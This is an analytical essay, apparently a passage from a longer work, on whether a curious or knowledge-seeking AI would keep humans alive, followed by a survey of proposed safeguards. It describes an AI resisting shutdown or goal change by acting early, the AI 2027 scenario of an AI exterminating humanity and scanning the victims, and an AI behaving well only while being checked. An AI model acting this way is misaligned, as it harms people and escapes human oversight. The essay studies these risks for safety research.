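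Researchers also need to check each substitute against results from whole bodies. Passini's team could test their simulation because doctors already knew which of the 62 drugs had endangered patients. As with the ink network, the data came from earlier harm of the kind the method could prevent.

### Would a patient AI need to destroy less?

A capable AI would have several advantages over the people who cut up the scrolls. It might invent the gentle method itself, which would raise $p$ and shorten the wait. It could learn from what past destructive work left behind, such as opened papyri, preserved brains and the records of old experiments. It could also make replicas to practise on, and it would not have to finish within a human lifetime. It would probably need to destroy much less than humans did to learn the same things.

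This depends on the AI having a reason to seek gentler methods. Scholars developed virtual unwrapping because they wanted to keep the scrolls as well as read them. By contrast, there was little sign that Japan's whaling programme had studied how far non-lethal methods could replace killing. An AI that placed no value on an object would invest in a gentle method only if it expected the method to provide more information or use fewer resources than destruction. Its capability could also make destruction more attractive by letting it get more information from the pieces.

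The AI would also need to believe it was secure. If it expected a rival to act first, or its developers to shut it down or change its goal, it would have the same reason to hurry as the agent whose object might be lost. It could then act impatiently even with a discount factor close to 1.

The example above assumed that the gentle method would reveal everything destruction could, and more. This is close enough to true for someone who only wants to read a scroll, but an AI with a completeness objective would also want the scroll's chemistry and fine structure, most of which a scan with voxels 2.4 micrometres wide leaves out. Suppose a gentle method revealed 900 of the 1,000 bits inside an object. By the dismantling condition, an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 per year would still take the object apart for the other 100 bits once watching it yielded less than 1 bit a year, unless dismantling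 it took too many resources or a better method seemed likely to arrive soon.

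## Would an AI that finds humans interesting keep them alive?

A patient AI could put off dismantling something for a long time, but it would still dismantle it once it had little left to learn from watching. Elon Musk's answer is that an AI would never reach this point with humans. He proposed a maximally curious AI in 2023, just after starting the AI company xAI. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, because programming it in would require someone to decide whose morality to use.

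Musk gave a fuller version of this argument in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Elon Musk*). He argued that an AI that wants to understand the universe has to exist and be intelligent, so it will want intelligence to spread. It also has to be curious about everything, including where humanity will go. Killing everyone would free up only enough material to increase the number of robots slightly, all of them alike, and the AI "would then lose the information associated with humanity". He added that these were probabilities, not certainties.

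The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, replied that the first step gives an AI no reason to keep humans. Musk expects AIs to become far more intelligent than people, so an AI that wanted to spread intelligence could make more AIs. The argument therefore depends on the second step, that people would stay interesting.

### More interesting than what?

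The condition for keeping an object in the simple model of a knowledge-seeking agent, with one added term, covers this dispute:

$$r>(1-\gamma)H+s.$$

As before, $r$ is the yield from watching, $H$ the yield from dismantling and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The added term, $s$, is what the AI could learn in each period by putting the same land, energy and atoms to another use. Musk is in effect claiming that $r$ will always exceed the right-hand side.

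He defends this by comparing Earth with Mars, which he finds boring because it has only rocks. Suppose people yield 100 bits per period and never become less interesting. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $H$ is 1,000 bits, the first term on the right is 10 bits. If the alternative is bare rock that yields 1 bit per period, the threshold is 11 bits and the AI keeps the people. But if the AI could rearrange the same material into something that yields 95 bits per period, the threshold is 105 bits and it destroys the people, even though they are still as interesting as before.

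Patel made this objection in the interview, saying that humans are "not as interesting as the thing it could turn us into" and asking why an AI wouldn't prefer robots. Musk answered that an AI needs variety as well as numbers, and that more copies of the same robot would add very little. Mowshowitz asks why the AI wouldn't then make the robots different.

Musk's point about variety is still his best argument. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber says in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Juergen Schmidhuber* that the rest of the solar system gets about 2 billion times as much sunlight as Earth. If an AI used all that sunlight and learned in proportion to the energy it used, taking Earth's share too would increase what it learned by only one part in 2 billion. It might easily learn more than that from people if nothing else resembled them.

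This argument has two weaknesses. First, an AI built on Earth would have to start with Earth's resources, which would be nearly everything it had at that stage. Second, people may not stay unique. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asks whether humans are more interesting than sentient lizard-people would be. Even if they are at first, he suggests, an AI that had studied humans for a thousand years might find the lizard-people more interesting. An AI that valued variety would have reason to keep some humans while it made lizard-people, but only if the humans still added more than a third species would in their place.

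### A machine that makes puzzles

Schmidhuber, who helped invent a kind of neural network once widely used in speech recognition, has also worked on a formal theory of curiosity. In the Fridman interview, he describes the history of science as a history of "compression progress". Johannes Kepler had a long list of observations of the planets. Once he realised that the planets move in ellipses, he could replace most of the list with a short description of each ellipse.

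Schmidhuber has argued that an AI that wanted to find simple explanations would be fascinated by humans and protect them, since humans produce science and art. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply in *Taking the AI's Perspective*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, that such an AI could get far more of what it wanted from machines. Each machine would use a short random number, called a seed, to calculate a long series of digits that looked random. It would then reveal the seed, giving the AI a simple explanation for the whole series.

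For example, suppose a machine prints a million bits calculated from a seed of 100 bits. Until the AI knows the seed, it needs about a million bits to describe the output. Afterwards it needs only about 100, provided it already knows how the machine works. This saves about 999,900 bits, and the machine can immediately provide the same saving again with a new seed, whereas Kepler took years to discover that planets move in ellipses. Yudkowsky put this objection to Schmidhuber in 2009, after Schmidhuber's talk on the subject.

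The objection works against an agent rewarded for compressing its observations. An agent that seeks information would learn nothing from another seed once it understood the machine, but it would eventually lose interest in people too.

For Musk's argument to work, then, the AI would need a specific goal, something like recording human history. But a designer who could give an AI that goal could presumably also give it the goal of treating people well.

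In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* (If Anyone Builds It), Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to an AI that loves symmetry. They point out that it could arrange the atoms in human bodies more symmetrically, or turn civilisation into factories for symmetrical objects. It would therefore be a mistake to argue that the AI would want to keep humans because their left and right sides roughly match and they make a lot of car wheels. Yudkowsky and Soares think people notice this mistake less easily when the goal is "truth", because truth sounds nicer than symmetry.

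They also give an example from biology, where some researchers once expected predators to evolve restraint so that they would not eat all their prey. In the late 1970s, Michael Wade and his colleagues bred beetles in conditions that favoured groups with small populations. None of the beetles evolved to eat less. Some laid fewer eggs, some took longer to grow up, and some ate larvae. The experiment shows that a process without human tastes can solve a problem in a way that humans find horrible. It is weak evidence about AI, because companies train AIs on human writing and reward them for behaviour that people like. The argument about the puzzle machines doesn't depend on this example.

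### If the AI loses interest

In the Fridman interview, Schmidhuber instead predicts that AIs will at first be "fascinated by life" and by the civilisation that produced them, and will want to understand both completely. Once they do, he expects them to "lose interest" and pay attention mainly to each other. He sees this loss of interest as a kind of protection for humans, at least in the long run.

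Musk and Schmidhuber both expect people to be safe, but for opposite reasons. Musk thinks an AI will never lose interest in people, so $r$ will never fall below the threshold. Schmidhuber thinks $r$ will fall below it, and that people will be safe because the AI has lost interest in them. Alexander agrees with Schmidhuber that a curious AI would eventually want to study something else, but he expects it to get rid of the people first.

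In the model, falling below the threshold makes the agent dismantle the object. Schmidhuber's conclusion follows only if two other things are true by then.

The first is that dismantling people would teach the AI nothing more, so $H$ is close to zero. This could happen if the AI had already learned everything it wanted to know by harmless methods. But Schmidhuber expects the AIs to want complete understanding, and with present methods, mapping a brain completely requires slicing it. The AIs might therefore do the most harm while they were still fascinated, and lose interest only after they had finished. How many people survived would depend on whether the AIs wanted to understand humans in general or every individual, and whether they had found a gentler way to scan a brain.

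The second is that the AIs have no other use for the space and material that people occupy, so $s$ is also close to zero. People are not curious about most ants, but builders still pour concrete over anthills. Schmidhuber is optimistic because almost all resources are beyond Earth. An AI that already had the rest of the solar system would lose very little by leaving Earth alone, but if it cared only about knowledge, it would have no reason to accept even a small loss.

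Schmidhuber also predicts trillions of different kinds of AI, competing with each other and spreading through the universe. With so many kinds, it is less reassuring that most would be indifferent to humans. If only one kind in a million had a use for Earth, that would still be at least a million kinds, and people would be safe only if something stopped all of them.

### The brain scans in *AI 2027*

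*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a well-known scenario about a race to build superhuman AI. In one of its two endings, "race", an AI kills people because they are in its way and then keeps a record of them. This AI, Consensus-1, is a joint successor that American and Chinese AIs secretly agree to build to serve their goals instead of humanity's. Consensus-1 fills much of the world with factories, and by mid-2030 it finds the remaining humans "too much of an impediment". It releases biological weapons that kill most people within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

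The next sentence is: "Robots scan the victims’ brains, placing copies in memory for future study or revival." A footnote adds, "Arguably this means only a few people actually died. Arguably." By 2035, the only remains of the earlier world are the brain scans and the genomes of animals and plants, all stored in a memory bank.

In the model's terms, then, the AI kills people because it has a better use for the land, not in order to study them, and the scans save some of $H$ afterwards. In Alexander's 2023 prediction, by contrast, the AI scans everyone first.

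*AI 2027* doesn't explain why it includes the scans. Its stated general aim was predictive accuracy, so its authors presumably thought that an AI like this one might keep a record. Doing so would fit the goals of Agent-4, the American AI whose interests Consensus-1 partly serves. *AI 2027* summarises these goals as doing impressive research, gaining knowledge and resources, and preserving and increasing its own power. An AI with these goals could find a use for the scans later, and it could not make them once the brains had decayed. Alexander, a co-author who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, could have taken the idea from his earlier post, but nothing in the scenario confirms this.

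In the same ending, the AIs have engineered human-like creatures that are to humans "what corgis are to wolves". These creatures sit in something like an office all day, looking at reports of the AIs' progress and approving of everything, which according to the scenario satisfies some of Agent-4's drives. This illustrates Yudkowsky and Soares's point that an AI that wants something from humans may be able to design a creature that provides more of it.

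A scenario is not evidence that any of this will happen. Other people who worry about AI takeover think humans have a better chance of surviving one. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an online post, gives a rough guess that about half of the people alive would die, with about a 25% chance of human extinction. It suggests that AIs might spare people for reasons other than curiosity, either because they care about humans a little or because other powerful beings, such as aliens, might reward them for keeping humans alive.

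Even slight concern for humans could make a large difference. *AI 2027* points out in a footnote that if Earth were special to Agent-4, it could preserve Earth and use material from Mercury and the asteroids instead. An AI that valued human lives for their own sake might give up one part in 2 billion of its resources to preserve them, even if it valued almost everything else more.

### Would copies be enough?

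Musk's worry that an AI would lose information by killing everyone applies mainly to an AI that doesn't scan people first. A good enough scan would preserve what they were like on the day they died, so the AI would lose only what they would have done next.

An AI that destroyed people by scanning them might be able to replace some of the information it would have gained from watching them by running simulations. Suppose that watching people yields 100 bits per period and that scanning them would yield 1,000. If simulations made from the scans yielded 91 bits per period, watching would have to yield 101 bits per period to justify keeping the originals, so the AI would no longer keep them. Nobody can make such simulations now. An AI that wanted to check its simulations against real people would also have a reason to keep some people alive until it had finished.

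The simulations would also not show what the real people would have done, because small errors would add up until the two histories diverged. This matters if the AI's goal is to observe humanity's actual future, which only the actual humans can provide. But if its goal is only to answer Musk's question about where humanity will go, Mowshowitz points out that the easiest answer to get right is "nowhere", which the AI could make true by killing everyone. He thinks Musk moves between two goals without noticing: understanding the universe and seeing as many interesting things as possible. Killing everyone makes the universe easier to understand, though it may also make it less interesting.

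Philosophers disagree about whether an accurate, running copy of someone's brain would be that person, which is probably why the footnote in *AI 2027* says "arguably". On either view, a scan that nobody runs doesn't think or feel anything, so the people in the memory bank are not living their lives. Whether they ever do so again depends on whether an AI finds a reason to revive them.

The AI might also run copies of people that are too crude to count as keeping anyone alive. Alexander suggests it could use simplified people like the citizens of the computer game *SimCity*, who have little more than preferences about traffic, if they took fewer resources and taught it what it wanted to know. He doesn't know whether more detailed simulations would be conscious, and he thinks the AI wouldn't care.

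If the copies were conscious, they could be worse off than people the AI kept alive. An AI could put a copy of a woman through the same frightening event a thousand times, restoring her to the same moment and changing one detail each time. This would be an excellent way to find out what caused her reactions, so a curious AI would have a reason to do it.

### Life as a research subject

Even if Musk were right that a curious AI would keep people alive, it might not treat them well. Patel pointed out that humans try to understand the universe but don't help chimpanzees expand, and asked him why an AI would help humans expand. Musk answered that humans could have exterminated chimpanzees but have instead created protected areas for them. When Patel asked whether this was the best humans could hope for, Musk said that Grok, xAI's model, would care about expanding human civilisation if it had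 the right values.

Human interest in chimpanzees has sometimes harmed them. American researchers infected chimpanzees with hepatitis for decades because the animals were similar enough to humans to catch it. The US National Institutes of Health ended its support for biomedical research on chimpanzees only in 2015, after a review found that other methods had made most of it unnecessary. Protected areas for chimpanzees exist largely because some people care about the animals or want them to survive, and not only because people want to learn more about them.

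Alexander makes a similar point about fruit flies, which are usually harmed by the many scientists who find them interesting. He suggests that an AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, let half of humanity flourish while making the other half suffer as a control group, or keep people in tanks and poke them to see what happens. He writes that scientists have sometimes built colonies of happy, healthy rats, but once they had seen the result, they went back to experiments such as measuring how long a rat would struggle before it drowned.

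Watching alone is often not enough to learn what causes what, so an AI that wanted to understand people would have a reason to experiment on them. If it valued only the results, it would have no reason to prefer harmless experiments.

An AI that wanted something from people would also have a reason to keep them using as few resources as possible. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to egg farming. Farmers still need chickens because nobody has a cheaper way to make eggs, but the cheapest way to keep chickens is often very unpleasant for them. Farmers have also bred chickens to lay more eggs or grow more meat, and some have breasts so large that they can't walk. Some farms now treat chickens better, but only because people who care about the birds have pressured them to.

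Humanity could survive even if the people alive today did not. An AI that wanted to learn about humans in general could keep a few thousand of them and breed more when it needed them. It might choose the parents, as cattle farmers do, to get people who were more interesting to study. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone would enjoy life in a population that an AI had optimised to be interesting.

The best reason to expect some freedom is that people behave differently when someone confines or watches them. If an AI wanted to know how humans live when nobody interferes, it would have to leave them alone, as biologists try to do with wild animals. For humans, this would probably be much better than living on a farm or in a tank. It is also close to what Musk has in mind when he says an AI would want to see how humanity develops.

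People's freedom would still be limited. Musk told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he doesn't expect humans to control something vastly more intelligent than they are, so people would be free only as long as the AI wanted them to be. He hopes for a future like the one in Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which powerful AIs that are generally fond of humans look after them and give them nearly everything they want. But an AI that was only curious about how people live without interference would have no reason to cure their diseases or end a famine, and it would probably interfere anyway if they tried to build another AI that could compete with it.

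## Objectives and limits that would remove the incentive

Curiosity alone gives an AI no lasting reason to keep people alive. Designers who want an AI to learn about people therefore have to change what they reward or limit what the AI can do.

One case is enough to compare the main proposals. Suppose an AI is building a model of Ana. It has read everything she has written, and it can keep watching her and talking to her. It could also scan her brain in a way that would kill her. In the main example of the simple model, the scan yields 1,000 bits, watching yields less over time, and the discount factor is 0.99. With these numbers, an AI whose only goal is to learn about Ana scans her in period 34.

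### A ceiling on the reward

Designers could stop rewarding the AI once its model of Ana is good enough, say at 1,200 bits. The AI could reach that ceiling just by watching her for 24 periods, but the scan gets it there faster. Its best plan is now to kill her with the scan in period 2, which scores about 1,172 discounted bits, compared with 1,107 for watching alone. The ceiling makes things worse in this example because it removes most of the AI's reason to watch her first.

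A lower ceiling is safer. If the ceiling is 300 bits, as it was for the agent that needed only 300, the scan gains the AI almost nothing. Designers could remove the advantage of speed by scoring the model only once, on a date late enough for watching to reach the ceiling. Scanning and watching would then score the same, but only if the AI were certain how good its model was. If watching gives the model a 99% chance of being above the ceiling, and a scan just before the date would raise that to 99.9%, the AI still scans her. Nick Bostrom made a similar point in 2014 about an AI told to make exactly a million paperclips, which might never stop checking that it had counted correctly.

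A ceiling limits what the AI can gain by killing Ana, but it doesn't give her life any value, so it is more useful when combined with a penalty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an AI five separate terms in order of priority: deferring to humans, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The task reward always lies between $-B$ and $B$, so the largest difference it can make is $2B$. Designers can then weight the penalty for an irreversible act to exceed that difference. If $B$ is 1,200 bits and a fatal scan scores −0.5 on the term for irreversible effects, that term needs more than 4,800 times the weight of the task. Without a ceiling, no fixed weight would be enough, because a scan might always yield enough to outweigh the penalty.

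### Rewarding only permitted sources

Designers could instead reward the AI only for knowledge from sources they have approved, such as conversations with Ana and records she has agreed to share. A fatal scan would then earn nothing. This blocks the scan more firmly than a ceiling does, because killing Ana would end the conversations and the AI would lose the reward it could have earned from them.

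American courts use a similar idea when they exclude evidence from illegal searches, partly so that the police have less to gain from making them. But it is hard to decide what counts as a permitted source. The list might reasonably include the brains of donors who have died, since scientists obtained Henry Molaison's that way before slicing it. The AI would then gain from Ana's death as long as it didn't appear to have caused it. In Edinburgh in 1828, William Burke and William Hare killed 16 people and sold the bodies to an anatomist who didn't ask enough questions.

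The AI might also pay a laboratory to scan people and then read the published results. To prevent this, the reward would have to depend on the whole history of each piece of knowledge, including what the AI did to bring it about. Even this change would remove only the reward for the knowledge itself. An AI that also had the goal of curing a disease would still have a reason to scan someone if the scan would help.

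### Penalties for irreversible change

A more general approach is to penalise an AI for changing the world in ways that nobody can undo. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed a measure called *relative reachability*. It compares the state $x$ that the AI's action leads to with the state $x_0$ that would have followed if the AI had done nothing:

$$\text{penalty}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(x_0;s)-R(x;s),\,0\big).$$

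Here $S$ is the set of all possible states, and $R(x;s)$ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how easily the AI could get from $x$ to $s$. The AI incurs a penalty for every state that its action has made harder to reach.

The measure penalises killing Ana, but not necessarily by much. A world with only two facts, whether Ana is alive and whether a vase is intact, has four possible states, and at first the AI can reach all of them. If it breaks the vase, it can never return to the two states with an intact vase, so the penalty is 0.5. Killing Ana also puts two states permanently out of reach, so it carries the same penalty. To penalise killing Ana more heavily than breaking the vase, designers would have to weight the states by how much people care about them.

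*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli published in 2020, replaces states with goals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ as

$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,a_0)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,a_0)}.$$

The first term is the ordinary reward. Each $Q_i$ is how well the AI could do at some extra goal $i$ after the action, $a_0$ is doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose there are three extra goals: keeping the lights on, stacking boxes and talking to Ana every day. After doing nothing, the AI could score 10 on each. After the scan, it could still score 10 on the first two but 0 on the third. The fraction is 10/30, so if the scan is worth 1,000 bits more than doing nothing, $\lambda$ has to be above 3,000 to prevent the scan.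 AUP also penalizes gains. If Ana could switch the AI off, killing her would make other goals easier to achieve, which would add to the penalty.

However, if none of the extra goals depended on Ana, the penalty could be zero. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP protects the agent's own options, which may differ from those of the people it affects. The paper instead starts with a limit on harm to the recipient of the AI's care, and uses other objectives only to choose among the actions that remain. Nayebi's term for irreversible effects is a version of AUP for an AI that can't observe the whole world, so it also depends on which extra goals the designers include.

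The choice of comparison also matters. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) notes that comparing the world with its starting state can penalise an AI for changes it didn't cause. The AI might then try to stop Ana from ageing or moving house. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids this, but it also means the AI is never penalised for doing nothing. If Ana starts choking, an AI that could save her can let her die without penalty and then scan her body.

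Comparing the AI with a person might prevent this. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal by Vanessa Kosoy to set the standard at the expected performance of an agent that always hands its decisions to a human. Most people would help Ana breathe, so an AI that let her choke would fall below this standard, provided the measure of performance counted her life.

Overman and Bayati replace AUP's extra goals with scores from several overseers, and adjust $\lambda$ after each action to keep the long-run rate of bad outcomes below a chosen target. This suits mistakes that an organisation can tolerate occasionally, such as faulty code, but with a fatal scan, $\lambda$ might rise only after somebody had died.

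### Exploring under a mentor

An AI might also kill someone just to find out what happens. Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove a result about agents that explore everything. If nothing such an agent can do leads to almost perfect reward forever, then every event, not only those that affect the agent itself, either happens or eventually becomes impossible for the agent to cause. "The AI fatally scans a living person" is one such event. The agent can never rule out that one more scan would lead to maximum reward from then on, so it keeps trying until it no longer can.

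Their alternative, an idealised agent called Mentee, lets a mentor choose its actions whenever it explores. The more Mentee expects to learn from the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of Mentee handing over control falls towards zero and that it eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor, if it doesn't look too far ahead. They also tested an approximate version on a 10 × 10 grid, where each square had a 20% chance of containing a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control in about 7% of its steps and did better than both the mentor and three agents that explored by themselves.

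A mentor who would never kill Ana would stop Mentee from scanning her as an experiment. But an AI with a completeness objective can learn from reading about brain scanning that the scan would earn reward, without experimenting. When Mentee isn't exploring, it does whatever it expects to earn the most reward, which here is the scan. Cohen and colleagues say that only Mentee's exploration is safe.

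They also describe Kosoy's stricter agent, which takes an action in a given state only if it has seen the mentor do so. That would protect Ana, but Kosoy's results are for worlds with a limited number of states that the agent can fully observe. In real life no two situations are identical, so the AI would have to judge which differences matter. Asking the mentor to veto dangerous actions isn't a complete solution either. Cohen and colleagues warn that a mentor might avoid a complicated and dangerous plan only because it was unfamiliar, and then fail to recognise the danger when the AI proposed it. For example, a mentor could approve every part of a new scanner without realising what it was for.

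### A predictor with no goal of its own

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes building an AI that doesn't pursue goals at all. On his website's *Research* page, he says this "Scientist AI" would be trained to "understand, explain and predict". It resembles Musk's curious AI but differs in what training rewards. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that learns from a fixed set of data. Training rewards it for giving the probabilities that those data and its starting assumptions justify, not for collecting more data. If asked how Ana's neurons were connected, it should report that it was very uncertain.

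The data must be fixed because an AI rewarded for accurate predictions might make the world more predictable. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier account of the proposal, raises this concern, as Orseau does. Bengio and colleagues therefore forbid any training signal that depends on what happens after people use a prediction. Later observations can enter the data for a new training run, but nobody may choose between versions of the predictor based on what happened after people used their predictions.

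A predictor could still develop a hidden goal by accident. Bengio and colleagues bound the probability of this by multiplying two numbers, the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that perform equally well and the largest factor by which training could increase that share. As an illustration, if the share were one in a million and training multiplied it by at most 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that both numbers should be small but haven't measured either, and they give requirements for parts of the system, not a finished design. Their argument also covers only harms that would take many coordinated errors or very large ones, so Ana could still die if the predictor had no hidden goal but wrongly predicted that a new scanner was harmless.

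In the 2025 proposal, the Scientist AI helps to suggest experiments, and it more often suggests those likely to reveal more. Humans then carry out the experiments and add the results to the data. A fatal scan of Ana could be one of the most informative experiments available, so this way of gathering data brings back the incentive that the predictor itself was supposed to lack.

The people running the experiments could stop it by refusing, and so could a second copy of the Scientist AI acting as a *guardrail*, which estimates the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. Bengio and colleagues exclude from their safety argument AI agents built around the predictor and data collection designed to steer it towards harm. A company that connected the predictor to laboratory robots and told them to perform the most informative experiments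 would have built something close to the original knowledge-seeking agent.

### Knowledge that researchers may not obtain

Human researchers also have reasons to run dangerous experiments, and they have adopted rules against some of them. In 1947, American judges at Nuremberg convicted German doctors who had experimented on prisoners in concentration camps, and set out ten principles that became known as the Nuremberg Code. The first makes voluntary consent essential. Another forbids experiments that researchers have reason to expect will kill or disable someone, except perhaps when the researchers are subjects too. Under the Code, scientists couldn't fatally scan Ana even if she agreed, but they could study her brain after she died naturally if she had donated it.

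The Code needed outside enforcement. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed about 400 Black men with syphilis in Alabama without treating the disease, even after penicillin became the standard cure. In 1974 Congress passed a law that led to review boards for research on people. Each board must have at least five members, including someone who isn't a scientist and someone from outside the institution. Boards weigh risks against the value of the knowledge, and they can waive consent for some low-risk studies, such as research on old medical records. But they can't approve killing a healthy volunteer, however valuable the results would be.

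Penalizing harm heavily works differently, because enough knowledge can still outweigh the penalty. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts the rate of harm, multiplied by a number $\beta$, from the outcome of each action. Suppose that designers set the penalty for Ana's death at a million bits. The AI won't kill her to learn 1,000 bits, but it will if examining her brain would let it learn two million. A larger penalty only raises the amount of knowledge needed to justify killing her. Committees that approve animal experiments often reason this way, weighing suffering against expected knowledge. Under a rule like the one in the Nuremberg Code, the value of the knowledge doesn't affect the decision.

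One way to write such a rule mathematically is to rank goals, so that the AI considers a lower goal only when its options are equally good on the higher one. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) shows that treating one outcome as infinitely bad leads to a two-level ranking, in which the AI first maximises the probability of avoiding that outcome and only then considers everything else. Taken literally, this rule would paralyse the AI. If talking to Ana raised her chance of dying by one in a billion, the AI would stay silent, however useful the conversation.

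The human rule also differs from the ranking because it limits the researcher's own conduct instead of setting a total to minimise. An AI that minimises the probability of deaths might lock Ana up for her own safety, or kill one person to stop him from scanning five others. A researcher who follows the Nuremberg Code may not kill a volunteer even to prevent a rival from killing five. The philosopher Robert Nozick called such limits on conduct *side constraints*.

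A rule against killing needs a risk threshold, because nearly everything carries some risk. But a limit on each action is not enough. If an AI takes a million actions, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, the chance of at least one death is about 63%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set one limit for each answer and another for the system's use as a whole.

To apply the rule, an AI would also have to understand things that people usually leave unsaid. Ana's signature isn't consent if she was misled, pressured or unable to understand the form, and a very persuasive AI might be pressuring her without threatening anyone. The AI would have to count a death as its own doing if it had hired someone else to cause it. It would also have to decide whether a scan kills someone if an accurate copy of her then runs on a computer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete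 Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives the easy case of a robot that refuses to fetch a coffee by car because the trip would break a higher rule against killing. It adds that such rules become much harder to apply when instructions are vague and outcomes uncertain.

The 2025 Scientist AI proposal would deal with vagueness by blocking an action if it probably breaks the rule under at least one plausible interpretation. This would forbid the scan without requiring the AI to settle the philosophy of copying, because the scan plausibly kills Ana. Review boards suggest the further safeguard that whoever wants the knowledge shouldn't decide whether the rule applies.

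### Whether training could install any of this

Astral Codex Ten objects that nobody knows how to give an AI a chosen goal reliably. Developers now reward some behaviour and discourage other behaviour, whereas debates around 2010 treated a long-term goal as something a programmer could write into a text file. Many different goals can produce the behaviour that developers reward. In an experiment described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level. An AI that refused to scan Ana in every test might similarly have learned not to harm people while someone was checking.

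The objection applies to the ceiling, the penalties and the consent rule as much as to curiosity, but it doesn't rule out training a model to refuse dependably. The same blog post mentions that ChatGPT refused to say good things about Hitler even after praising a series of other historical figures. This is some evidence that developers can train a firm prohibition, but the conversations took place in 2023 and the chatbot had no incentive to give in.

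Astral Codex Ten proposes training AIs to follow orders first. People already use such AIs for ordinary work, so developers can find and correct mistakes before the systems become very powerful. An obedient AI told to be curious would also stop dissecting people if its owner objected. But obedience is another goal that training has to instill, and an owner could order the scan.

Nayebi argues that separate safety terms turn the problem into the more ordinary one of learning each term accurately. In his single-step model, the upper bound on the probability of a safety failure is proportional to the size of the errors. However, keeping the errors small requires the learned goals to be nearly right in every possible situation. Training data would rarely include a fatal scan, so a large error there could easily go unnoticed.

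Bengio and colleagues try to avoid the objection by not giving the predictor a goal. If training never rewards the predictor for its effects on the world, it has less reason to learn a distorted version of such a reward. This is the most direct reply, but it depends on a system that nobody has yet built at scale, and it protects Ana only if the people and machines that collect the data are safe too.

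Some limits don't depend on what the AI has learned. A hospital can keep its scanners off the network and require two people to start one. Then the AI can't use a scanner to kill Ana, whatever its goal, unless it gets around the controls or persuades the two people to help.
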